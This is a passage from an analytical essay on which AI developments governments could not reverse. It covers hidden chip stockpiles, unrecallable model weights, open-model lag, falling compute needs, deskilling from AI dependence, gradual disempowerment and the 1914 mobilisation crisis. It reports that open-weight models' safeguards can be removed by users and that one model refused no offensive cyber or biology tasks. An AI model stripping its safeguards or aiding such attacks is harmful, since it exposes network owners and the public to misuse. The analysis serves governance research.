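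A large computing cluster also uses a lot of electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts and 100,000 would draw 140. The smaller load might pass for an ordinary factory's, but the larger one would be far harder to explain. Barnett notes that satellite images and studies of power infrastructure could help inspectors find a cluster that size. States could also agree to site visits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

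Chips also wear out. If they fail at the rate assumed earlier, little more than a third of a hidden stock will still work after five years, and its owner can't replace the rest without finding new suppliers. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an unexplained gap in plutonium accounts can worry negotiators for generations. A gap in chip accounts becomes less important over time if governments can prevent new deliveries.

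The last difference, which favours a cheat, is that inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires but not how many chips a dangerous model requires, and the number of chips keeps falling. If chips fail at the same rate and training methods become three times as efficient each year, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips could do as much after three years as 150,000 could at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some AI research as well as the chips.

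## Model weights and methods that cannot be recalled

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks scattered chips would be difficult to bring back under control, while a state that refuses inspections could later allow them. The five he rates as almost impossible to reverse all involve trained models or the methods behind them.

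### Why nobody can recall a published model

The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable disk and download in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If 1,000 people had a copy and a government had a 99% chance of finding and erasing each one, it would miss ten copies on average and have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding them all. Any surviving copy contains the whole model and can be used to replace the rest, whereas an inspector who overlooks 1% of a country's plutonium has missed only 1% of its potential bombs.

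Deletion is hard to prove even if the developer never published the weights. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a foreign government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and argues that tamper-proof records would not prove it, because somebody might have extracted the weights without leaving a trace, and the developer is best placed to do that. South Africa could show inspectors uranium that matched its production records, but weights cannot be checked this way because copying a file leaves nothing missing from the original disk.

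A developer that serves a model from its own machines keeps much more control over who uses it than one that publishes the weights. It can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, block users or withdraw the model, although customers who depend on it may object. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

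A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone running such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. In a separate evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

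Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication, but without the developer's consent. It may do less damage if the thief keeps the model private, but then the developer may never find out. Barnett warns that it may be too late for a government to start monitoring a developer that has already trained a dangerous model, because somebody could have taken a copy. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded.

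### How soon open models catch up

Frontier companies mostly offer their best models as hosted services. A capability can no longer be recalled once somebody publishes an open-weight model that also has it. Researchers estimate how long this takes from the age of the closed models that the best open models can match.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the best models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favours open models, because it counts one as matching an older model if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's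 actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would be seven or eight months. Companies also hold back some of their most capable closed models, so the comparison omits them.

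In July 2026, AISI published a comparison limited to cyber capabilities. Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had it attack simulated networks without human help. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines AISI's results with CAISI's findings from the same month.

| Test | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
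|---|---|---|---|
| UK, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| US, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US, overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has only a few simulations, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected network. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across five domains. The trend is unclear. The gap has narrowed by AISI's tests, which had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI had earlier found an average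 lag of three months.

A lag of four to eight months between closed and open models leaves governments little time to react. The proposed Chip Security Act would have given officials six months just to set a requirement for locating chips. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

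But the lag could change, because each release depends on a company's decision to publish. Chinese companies developed all the open models in these comparisons. The Chinese government could probably lengthen the lag by ordering them to stop publishing, an order the American government has no authority to give. Neither government could withdraw the models that are already public.

### The case for publishing weights

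Open-weight models have substantial benefits. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and do safety research that requires access to the weights. They can also be much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time. Openness probably explains only part of the difference, but it helps lower prices because any company with suitable chips can offer an open model.

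One benefit of open models is that no one can recall them. A hospital that builds its records system around an open model knows that no supplier can change or discontinue the model. But no supplier can take the model away from a criminal who uses it to break into the hospital's network, either.

Whether a developer should publish a model immediately depends on the benefits lost by waiting and the harm that waiting might prevent. Suppose publishing the model is worth 10 units a month more to society than hosting it, and there is a 2% chance that the open model would enable an attack that does 10,000 units of damage. Six months of hosted testing would mean losing 60 units of benefit. If the testing would reliably reveal the danger, it would avoid an expected loss of 200, so the developer should wait. If the chance of an attack is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to 50 and the developer should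 publish immediately.

Releasing an open model would add little danger if an equally capable one were already public, and it would still give users more choice. The irreversible step is therefore the first open release at each new level of capability. A developer may argue that somebody else will take that step within months. If every developer reasons this way, they could all publish models that each would rather have kept closed, like the players in Tan's race. Even a few months' delay is useful if defenders use the time to repair weaknesses that the closed models have exposed.

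The case for publishing a model's weights is therefore good when the model is well behind the frontier and similar closed models have caused little harm. It is much weaker when the model is more capable at cyberattacks or biology than any earlier model, because a delay of a few months for hosted testing would be minor compared with the damage it might prevent.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

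Even if nobody publishes a dangerous model, better training methods make it easier for other people to build one. Suppose training it takes an amount of computing C0 today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is C0 divided by g to the power t. Setting that equal to a smaller amount, C1, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

The table applies the formula to several rates of progress. The last two columns show when 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, could do a job that now takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips of the same type, given the same training time.

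| Yearly fall in computing needed | Hundredfold fall | From 10,000 chips to 16 | From 100,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.9 years | 8.0 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |

The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, collects estimates from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

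### Why the estimates disagree

The widely used figure of 3× a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, between 2012 and 2023. Their starting point was a formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially, as if each year's better methods had enlarged the model and its data. The growth that best fits the historical results gives the rate of progress.

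*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, estimates 16× to 60× per year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. It fits a line to the models that reached a given capability with the least computing, so it measures how quickly the computing needed to match somebody else's achievement falls. The result may be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Reasoning models also do some of their computing when they answer questions, which is left out when only training is counted.

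Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient depend heavily on which models a researcher compares, as two examples based on Epoch AI's data show. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 beat its score 21 months later with about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies that efficiency improved by at least 2.8× a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched its score three months later with about 4.0 × 10²⁴, which implies an improvement of nearly 4,000× a year.

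The 4,000-fold figure overstates how much methods improved. DeepSeek's methods were probably already more efficient in February, so the second calculation treats a difference between two companies as progress over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a similar case that careless analysis would record as growth of 5¹²× a year, or about 244 million-fold. The same error can occur in statistical models that assume every company's methods are equally good at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, has argued that correcting this could reduce a published growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

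The level of capability chosen as a target also affects how much improvement is credited to methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that methods would have looked less important with an easier target, which early systems could reach with a little more computing, and would have been credited with almost all of the improvement with a harder one, which early systems might never have reached.

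Researchers also disagree about the source of the gains. The newsletter's author thinks most of them may come from better training data. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the computing to train. Distillation requires an existing model, so each frontier model makes the next developer's task cheaper.

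Another explanation is that some methods help mainly in large training runs. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from companies doing ever larger training runs rather than from a stream of new ideas. If so, the owner of a small hidden cluster would gain less from better methods than the table suggests, and limiting the size of training runs would also slow the gains in efficiency.

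The evidence for this is thin, though it would be encouraging for regulators if true. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, while the main conclusions concern training runs 100,000 times as large. The experiments also left out gains from better data and post-training, which a small developer might exploit more easily.

### What happens to a fixed compute limit

Suppose a government bans training runs that use more than a tenth of the compute it thinks a dangerous model would need. By the formula above, that tenfold margin lasts about two years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, one year at 10×, and about seven months at 60×. After that, the rule would allow the kind of training run it was meant to prevent.

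The government could lower the limit each year, but it would have to guess how fast. If it cut the limit threefold a year while the requirement fell tenfold, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years, and the original margin would be gone. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem because more people can afford a given amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with methods that improve threefold a year, that would reduce the cost of a $100m training run to less than $2m in three years. The report concludes that monitoring must either cover a lot of computing from the start or expand over time.

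A fixed limit can still be useful for a year or two, especially if it starts well below the danger level. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research into better methods for a halt of more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier now, so officials could track them and interview them about their work. That would be much harder if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems took over the research.

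### Could people forget how to build frontier AI?

If governments restricted research for long enough, some of the knowledge might disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made this argument about nuclear weapons. Textbooks preserve the physics, but weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and have to learn through practice. If one generation of designers retired without training the next, a country that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent much of the technology.

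Their evidence includes the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, whose founders thought designing the bomb would be fairly easy once they had the material. The first plan was for 43 people, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, but the technical staff grew to about 3,000 in less than three years. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Producing plutonium in a devastated country accounts for much of that time, but the Soviet designers also had to develop the practical skills themselves.

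MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their claim. They suggest the skills might take about two generations to vanish. Anyone starting again would know how hard the task was, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and other military technology. A crude weapon might also need much less skill than the designs in modern arsenals.

The argument fails for model weights. A trained model is the finished product, and people can run it without knowing how its developers made it. They need suitable chips and software, but those are far more common than the skills of a frontier laboratory. A bomb is also a finished product, but each new one has to be built, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them.

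It works better for training methods. Published papers and code will survive, but a very large training run also takes experience, for example in judging which data to use and which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. If few people can advance the frontier, as Barnett believes, a long ban could leave a shortage of them. Mackenzie and Spinardi found a similar shortage among bomb designers, with only a few dozen fully experienced ones left in the United States.

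But AI skills would probably fade more slowly than bomb-making skills. Engineers could maintain many of them by training small models and running existing ones, which a ban on frontier training might well allow. The speed of copying also suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier in AI. Soviet scientists needed four years even with a detailed description of the bomb, whereas open-weight developers match closed models within months, without access to their weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because AI developers already have experienced teams and chips, and can study a rival's hosted model. It also reflects how quickly knowledge spreads in an active field, so it can't show how much would remain after 40 years of inactivity.

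Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. A government that wanted to make a halt in AI hard to reverse could similarly disband frontier training teams and move their members to other work. It would have to keep them from joining a secret programme or a foreign rival, because they would retain their skills for many years.

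## Dependence on AI systems already in use

AI researchers who stop training frontier models may keep their skills for years, but their customers could lose the ability to work without AI much sooner. A hospital that has used AI for a decade may employ doctors who never learned to do the job without it. The hospital could switch the AI off without breaking any contract, but this would be hard because its staff would have stopped practising some skills and never learned others.

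Customers may depend on one model, on one supplier or on AI in general. A company that can move to a competitor's model in a day depends little on its supplier, but it may still be unable to operate without AI.

### How early customers can tip a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that a market can settle on one technology largely by luck. His model depends on increasing returns, where a product becomes more valuable to new customers as more people adopt it. As Hila (2026) summarises the result in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, learning, network effects and economies of scale can make a widely used product a better choice than a superior rival.

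Suppose two AI systems, A and B, compete for companies that arrive one at a time in random order. Half are law firms, which value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half are engineering firms, which value A at 8 and B at 10. Each customer a system already has adds 0.5 to its value for the next company, perhaps because more software works with that system.

The first two arrivals are law firms, the third is an engineering firm and the next four are law firms. Each chooses the system it prefers, so A has six customers and B has one. The eighth is an engineering firm. It would get 8 + 6 × 0.5 = 11 from A and 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 from B, so it chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later. With these numbers, once a system leads by five customers, every later customer chooses it, and one system gets that far ahead after 25 arrivals on average. B would have won if more engineering firms had happened to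 come first.

Once 100 companies use A and none use B, a new version of B would have to be worth about 50 more to win a single customer. If all 100 switched together, they would keep the network benefits, and even a slight improvement could make the move worthwhile.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that economists had few convincing examples of a market stuck with an inferior product. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor. A wartime US Navy study had favoured it, but August Dvorak, who held the patent, may have run the study himself. In a 1956 government experiment, typists who retrained on his keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists given extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that somebody can profit by organising a switch that would bring large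 gains. The owner of B, for instance, could give its system away to the first few dozen customers.

This objection is strong when the choice is between AI products. People instruct most language models in ordinary language, so switching models is usually easier than learning a new keyboard layout, although a company may have to retest its software. The objection is weaker when the alternative is working without AI. The developer of a better model can earn large profits from customers who switch, but nobody would earn anything comparable by persuading hospitals to maintain their doctors' ability to work without AI.

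Hila extends Arthur's argument to the habit of checking what AI produces. Checking takes time, so each user may sensibly skip it, but shared standards of accuracy fall if everyone does. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off, and argues that professional rules could prevent the decline. He doesn't expect users to skip checks permanently, since those who see a model make repeated errors may start checking again.

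### Three withdrawals of AI models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the older model's manner, and others had built their work around it. After they protested, OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within about a week. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface throughout.

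On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the company went ahead on 13 February. The 0.1% figure understates demand because most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which no longer offered GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, most subscribers had moved to other models within six months.

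The US government forced a much faster withdrawal that June. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order to block all foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

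Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but few could have come to depend on it in three days. In India, for example, developers and companies had only just begun experimenting with it, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Users could also turn to other models. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Existing sessions ended with an error, and software that called Fable 5 failed until its developers chose another model.

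Some users thought the substitutes were inadequate. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while China's GLM-5.2 replaced it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. The outage had lasted nearly 19 days, though the title of Bove's Fortune report, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), gives a shorter period. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a filter that blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

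The shutdown doesn't seem to have made European companies much more cautious. A researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said most still put AI adoption and productivity ahead of independence from foreign suppliers, though they were becoming more concerned about it.

The US military's move away from Claude began in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

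The military used Claude on classified networks, partly through software from the defence contractor Palantir. Trump gave agencies such as the Department of War six months, until late August, to phase it out. OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement to supply models for classified work, but signing a new supplier takes far less time than rebuilding and approving the systems that use its models. The six-month deadline is therefore a better guide than the speed of the OpenAI deal to how long replacing Claude was expected to take, although it could have taken longer.

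The legal dispute continued past that deadline. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

These withdrawals suggest that customers are only weakly locked in to a particular model. They also confirm that a government can make a company withdraw a hosted model within hours, which it couldn't do with a model whose weights were already public. But in each case users could switch to another AI system. Withdrawing every frontier model at once would be a much harder test of dependence on AI, because many users would have to rely on their own skills.

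### Losing the skill to work without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that might become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

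The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also didn't test whether the doctors recovered after working without AI for a while.

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring skills in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised alone. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not suffer the same loss. In a January 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% in a test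 afterwards, while the others averaged 67%.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use such findings to build a mathematical model of a society that gradually hands its work to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill and K is AI capability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, and D̄ is the average share across the population. In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do, at a speed set by α, and forget when they delegate, at a speed set by β. With the small number ε, somebody with no skill can start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ).

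Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They call the point of steepest decline, at about 0.85, the critical threshold K*. They named the result the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises the populations that live on it.

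### Checking the model

K* is a result of this model, and nobody has observed it in a real workforce. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Besides AI capability, the threshold of 0.85 partly reflects where the simulated people started and the random variation in the simulations. In a version of the calculation where people began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated only 2% of their tasks, skill stayed close to 1 at every K below 1.

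The forgetting rates are also less reliable than they look, because Park and colleagues calculated each one from a single result, using β = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

| Skill | Decline | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
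| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

A formula with one adjustable number will always fit one result, so these fits do not test the model. The mathematics figure comes from comparing students who learned less with students who learned more, so it does not measure forgetting. For flying, Park and colleagues treated the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill. They inferred the GPS figure from a correlation between GPS use and declining spatial memory.

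The simulations use a forgetting rate of 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.05 per step, but the length of a step is unspecified. The 200 simulated steps would last almost four years if each were a week, or almost 17 years if each were a month.

Park and colleagues also fitted their first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The fit was close, but the data end before most students had used a chatbot. The average score across OECD countries fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points came after 2018, a period that included the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish causation.

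In the model, people who have lost nearly all their skill regain it slowly because they learn by building on what they already know. With the simulation's parameter values and no delegation, a person at half of full skill learns about 13 times as fast as a person at 1%. Park and colleagues conclude that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation.

The paper's equations don't support that conclusion. If people delegate everything, skill falls from 80% to 1% in 146 steps. If they then do everything themselves, it returns to 80% in 105 steps, so a loss that took ten years would take about seven to reverse. The paper gives a recovery time of about 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. Real recovery could still be much slower than the equations imply, especially if a profession had lost its teachers and people couldn't stop relying on AI while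 new teachers learned the skill.

The paper also claims that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill. At a K of 0.90, final skill rises from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% increase. But people start at 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their skill. Even if they do 40% of tasks without AI, they end at 0.528.

Regular practice at working without AI is still a sensible precaution, and the case for it doesn't depend on K*. America's aviation regulator already encourages airline pilots to fly manually when conditions allow. An outage like Fable 5's provides little such practice, because most users switch to another model.

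### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if each AI system does what its developer intended. Economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them.

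If a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers' wages and spending, a strike that halves this income costs it 40% of its revenue. If workers later provide only 20%, because most revenue comes from taxing AI companies, the same strike costs it 10%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil income and can give less attention to their citizens. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order.

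Competition would encourage institutions to let AI make more decisions. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments similarly fear falling behind foreign rivals. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Those skills could then disappear before AI is good enough to replace them, which would make it more tempting to rely on AI anyway.

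The usual remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich while losing influence over how the economy develops. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

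The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced, asking in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) when humans were ever in control and why AI wouldn't be decentralised, with many human owners. Widespread ownership would help people keep their incomes, but it would protect their influence only if they could still enforce their property rights against a government that no longer needed their work.

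*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. If institutions already serve people badly, the feedback meant to correct them may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. People would then have less to lose, but further losses would be harder to stop.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a more serious objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and start conflicts, so the path could branch or reverse. He expects that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

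Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support him. GPT-4o's users made OpenAI reverse a decision within days, and the American government suspended a major model over a security concern. But those users wanted more access to AI, and the government dropped its controls in less than three weeks. Opposition to one company's decision is also much easier to organise than opposition to a technology that most employers use.

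In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit answers a related objection, that states, economies and culture can correct one another. He accepts that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but argues that people who rely on this overlook that all three would need humans less. This is a good answer about the distant future, but it is less convincing about the next few years, when workers can still strike and voters can still remove governments. The disagreement is largely about whether people will react while those powers still work, which argument alone cannot settle.

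### How far dependence has gone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income, along with new measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Workers' share of income shows little sign of disempowerment so far. In the United States, they put it at around 60% of output, where it has stayed for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70% of output.

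Many people use AI without relying on it for most of their work. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week by late 2025, but a Gallup survey at the end of that year found that only 12% of American employees used AI at work every day, and 49% never did. Adoption has continued to grow. In 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that the Indian technology company TCS would provide Claude to 50,000 employees.

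Dependence is probably deepest among software developers, including those who build AI. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. The company warns that it could lose visibility into parts of its operations. Usage limits disrupted most companies in the November survey of Claude's customers, which suggests that many would struggle at first without Claude.

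Most of the economy could probably still return to working without AI, at a considerable but bearable cost, though some software companies might already find it very hard. Adoption figures can't settle this, because they count how many people use AI, not how well those people would do without it. Employers could find out by scheduling regular days without AI and comparing the results. A hospital that did this would learn how many growths its doctors miss when working without AI, and would also keep them in practice.

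## Military timetables and rivals: July 1914 and the AI race

A hospital can test how well its doctors work without AI at almost any time, because no rival gains much in the meantime. Governments in a military crisis often feel they cannot pause even briefly, since an enemy might use the time to get ahead. The standard example is the crisis of July 1914, which many writers have used to argue that preparations for war can build until nobody in charge can stop them.

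On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with Germany's encouragement, declared war on it a month later. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. These powers kept only part of their armies under arms in peacetime. Before a large war they had to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and taking them to the frontier by train. Mobilisation could multiply an army's strength in two weeks, according to Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984).

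### Four days of orders

Russia began secret preparations on 25 July, and on 29 July it openly mobilised against Austria-Hungary alone. It could still have sent the reservists home, but Austria-Hungary would then have been free to crush Serbia. Russian generals had no plan for a partial mobilisation, and they warned the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that improvising one would disrupt the railways too badly for Russia to mobilise against Germany later. Van Evera suspects they exaggerated, because they thought a partial mobilisation was dangerous anyway.

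On 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation, which included the German frontier. He cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, shortly before the orders were due to go out. The next afternoon his advisers persuaded him to go ahead, and Russia ordered general mobilisation at about 6 pm.

Even then, Russia could have stopped. Its army needed weeks to assemble and could have waited behind its own border. But a halt would have thrown the railways into confusion while Sazonov feared that Germany was mobilising in secret. Russia also could not undo the effect its order had on Berlin.

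The German government received reliable confirmation of the Russian order at 11:45 am on 31 July and began preliminary mobilisation at 1 pm. It then gave Russia 12 hours to stop its preparations and asked France whether it would stay neutral. Germany could have extended the deadline, but its war plan required most of the army to defeat France quickly and then turn east before Russia was ready. Every day that Russia prepared and Germany didn't made the plan less likely to work.

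Germany declared war on Russia and ordered full mobilisation on 1 August. Other countries could mobilise and keep negotiating, but the German plan combined mobilisation with attack. It required the army to seize Liège, a Belgian city with a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could strengthen its defences or destroy its bridges and tunnels. Belgium would start doing so as soon as it mobilised in response, so German troops had to move almost at once. The planners kept the Liège operation secret from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the Kaiser may not have known about it either.

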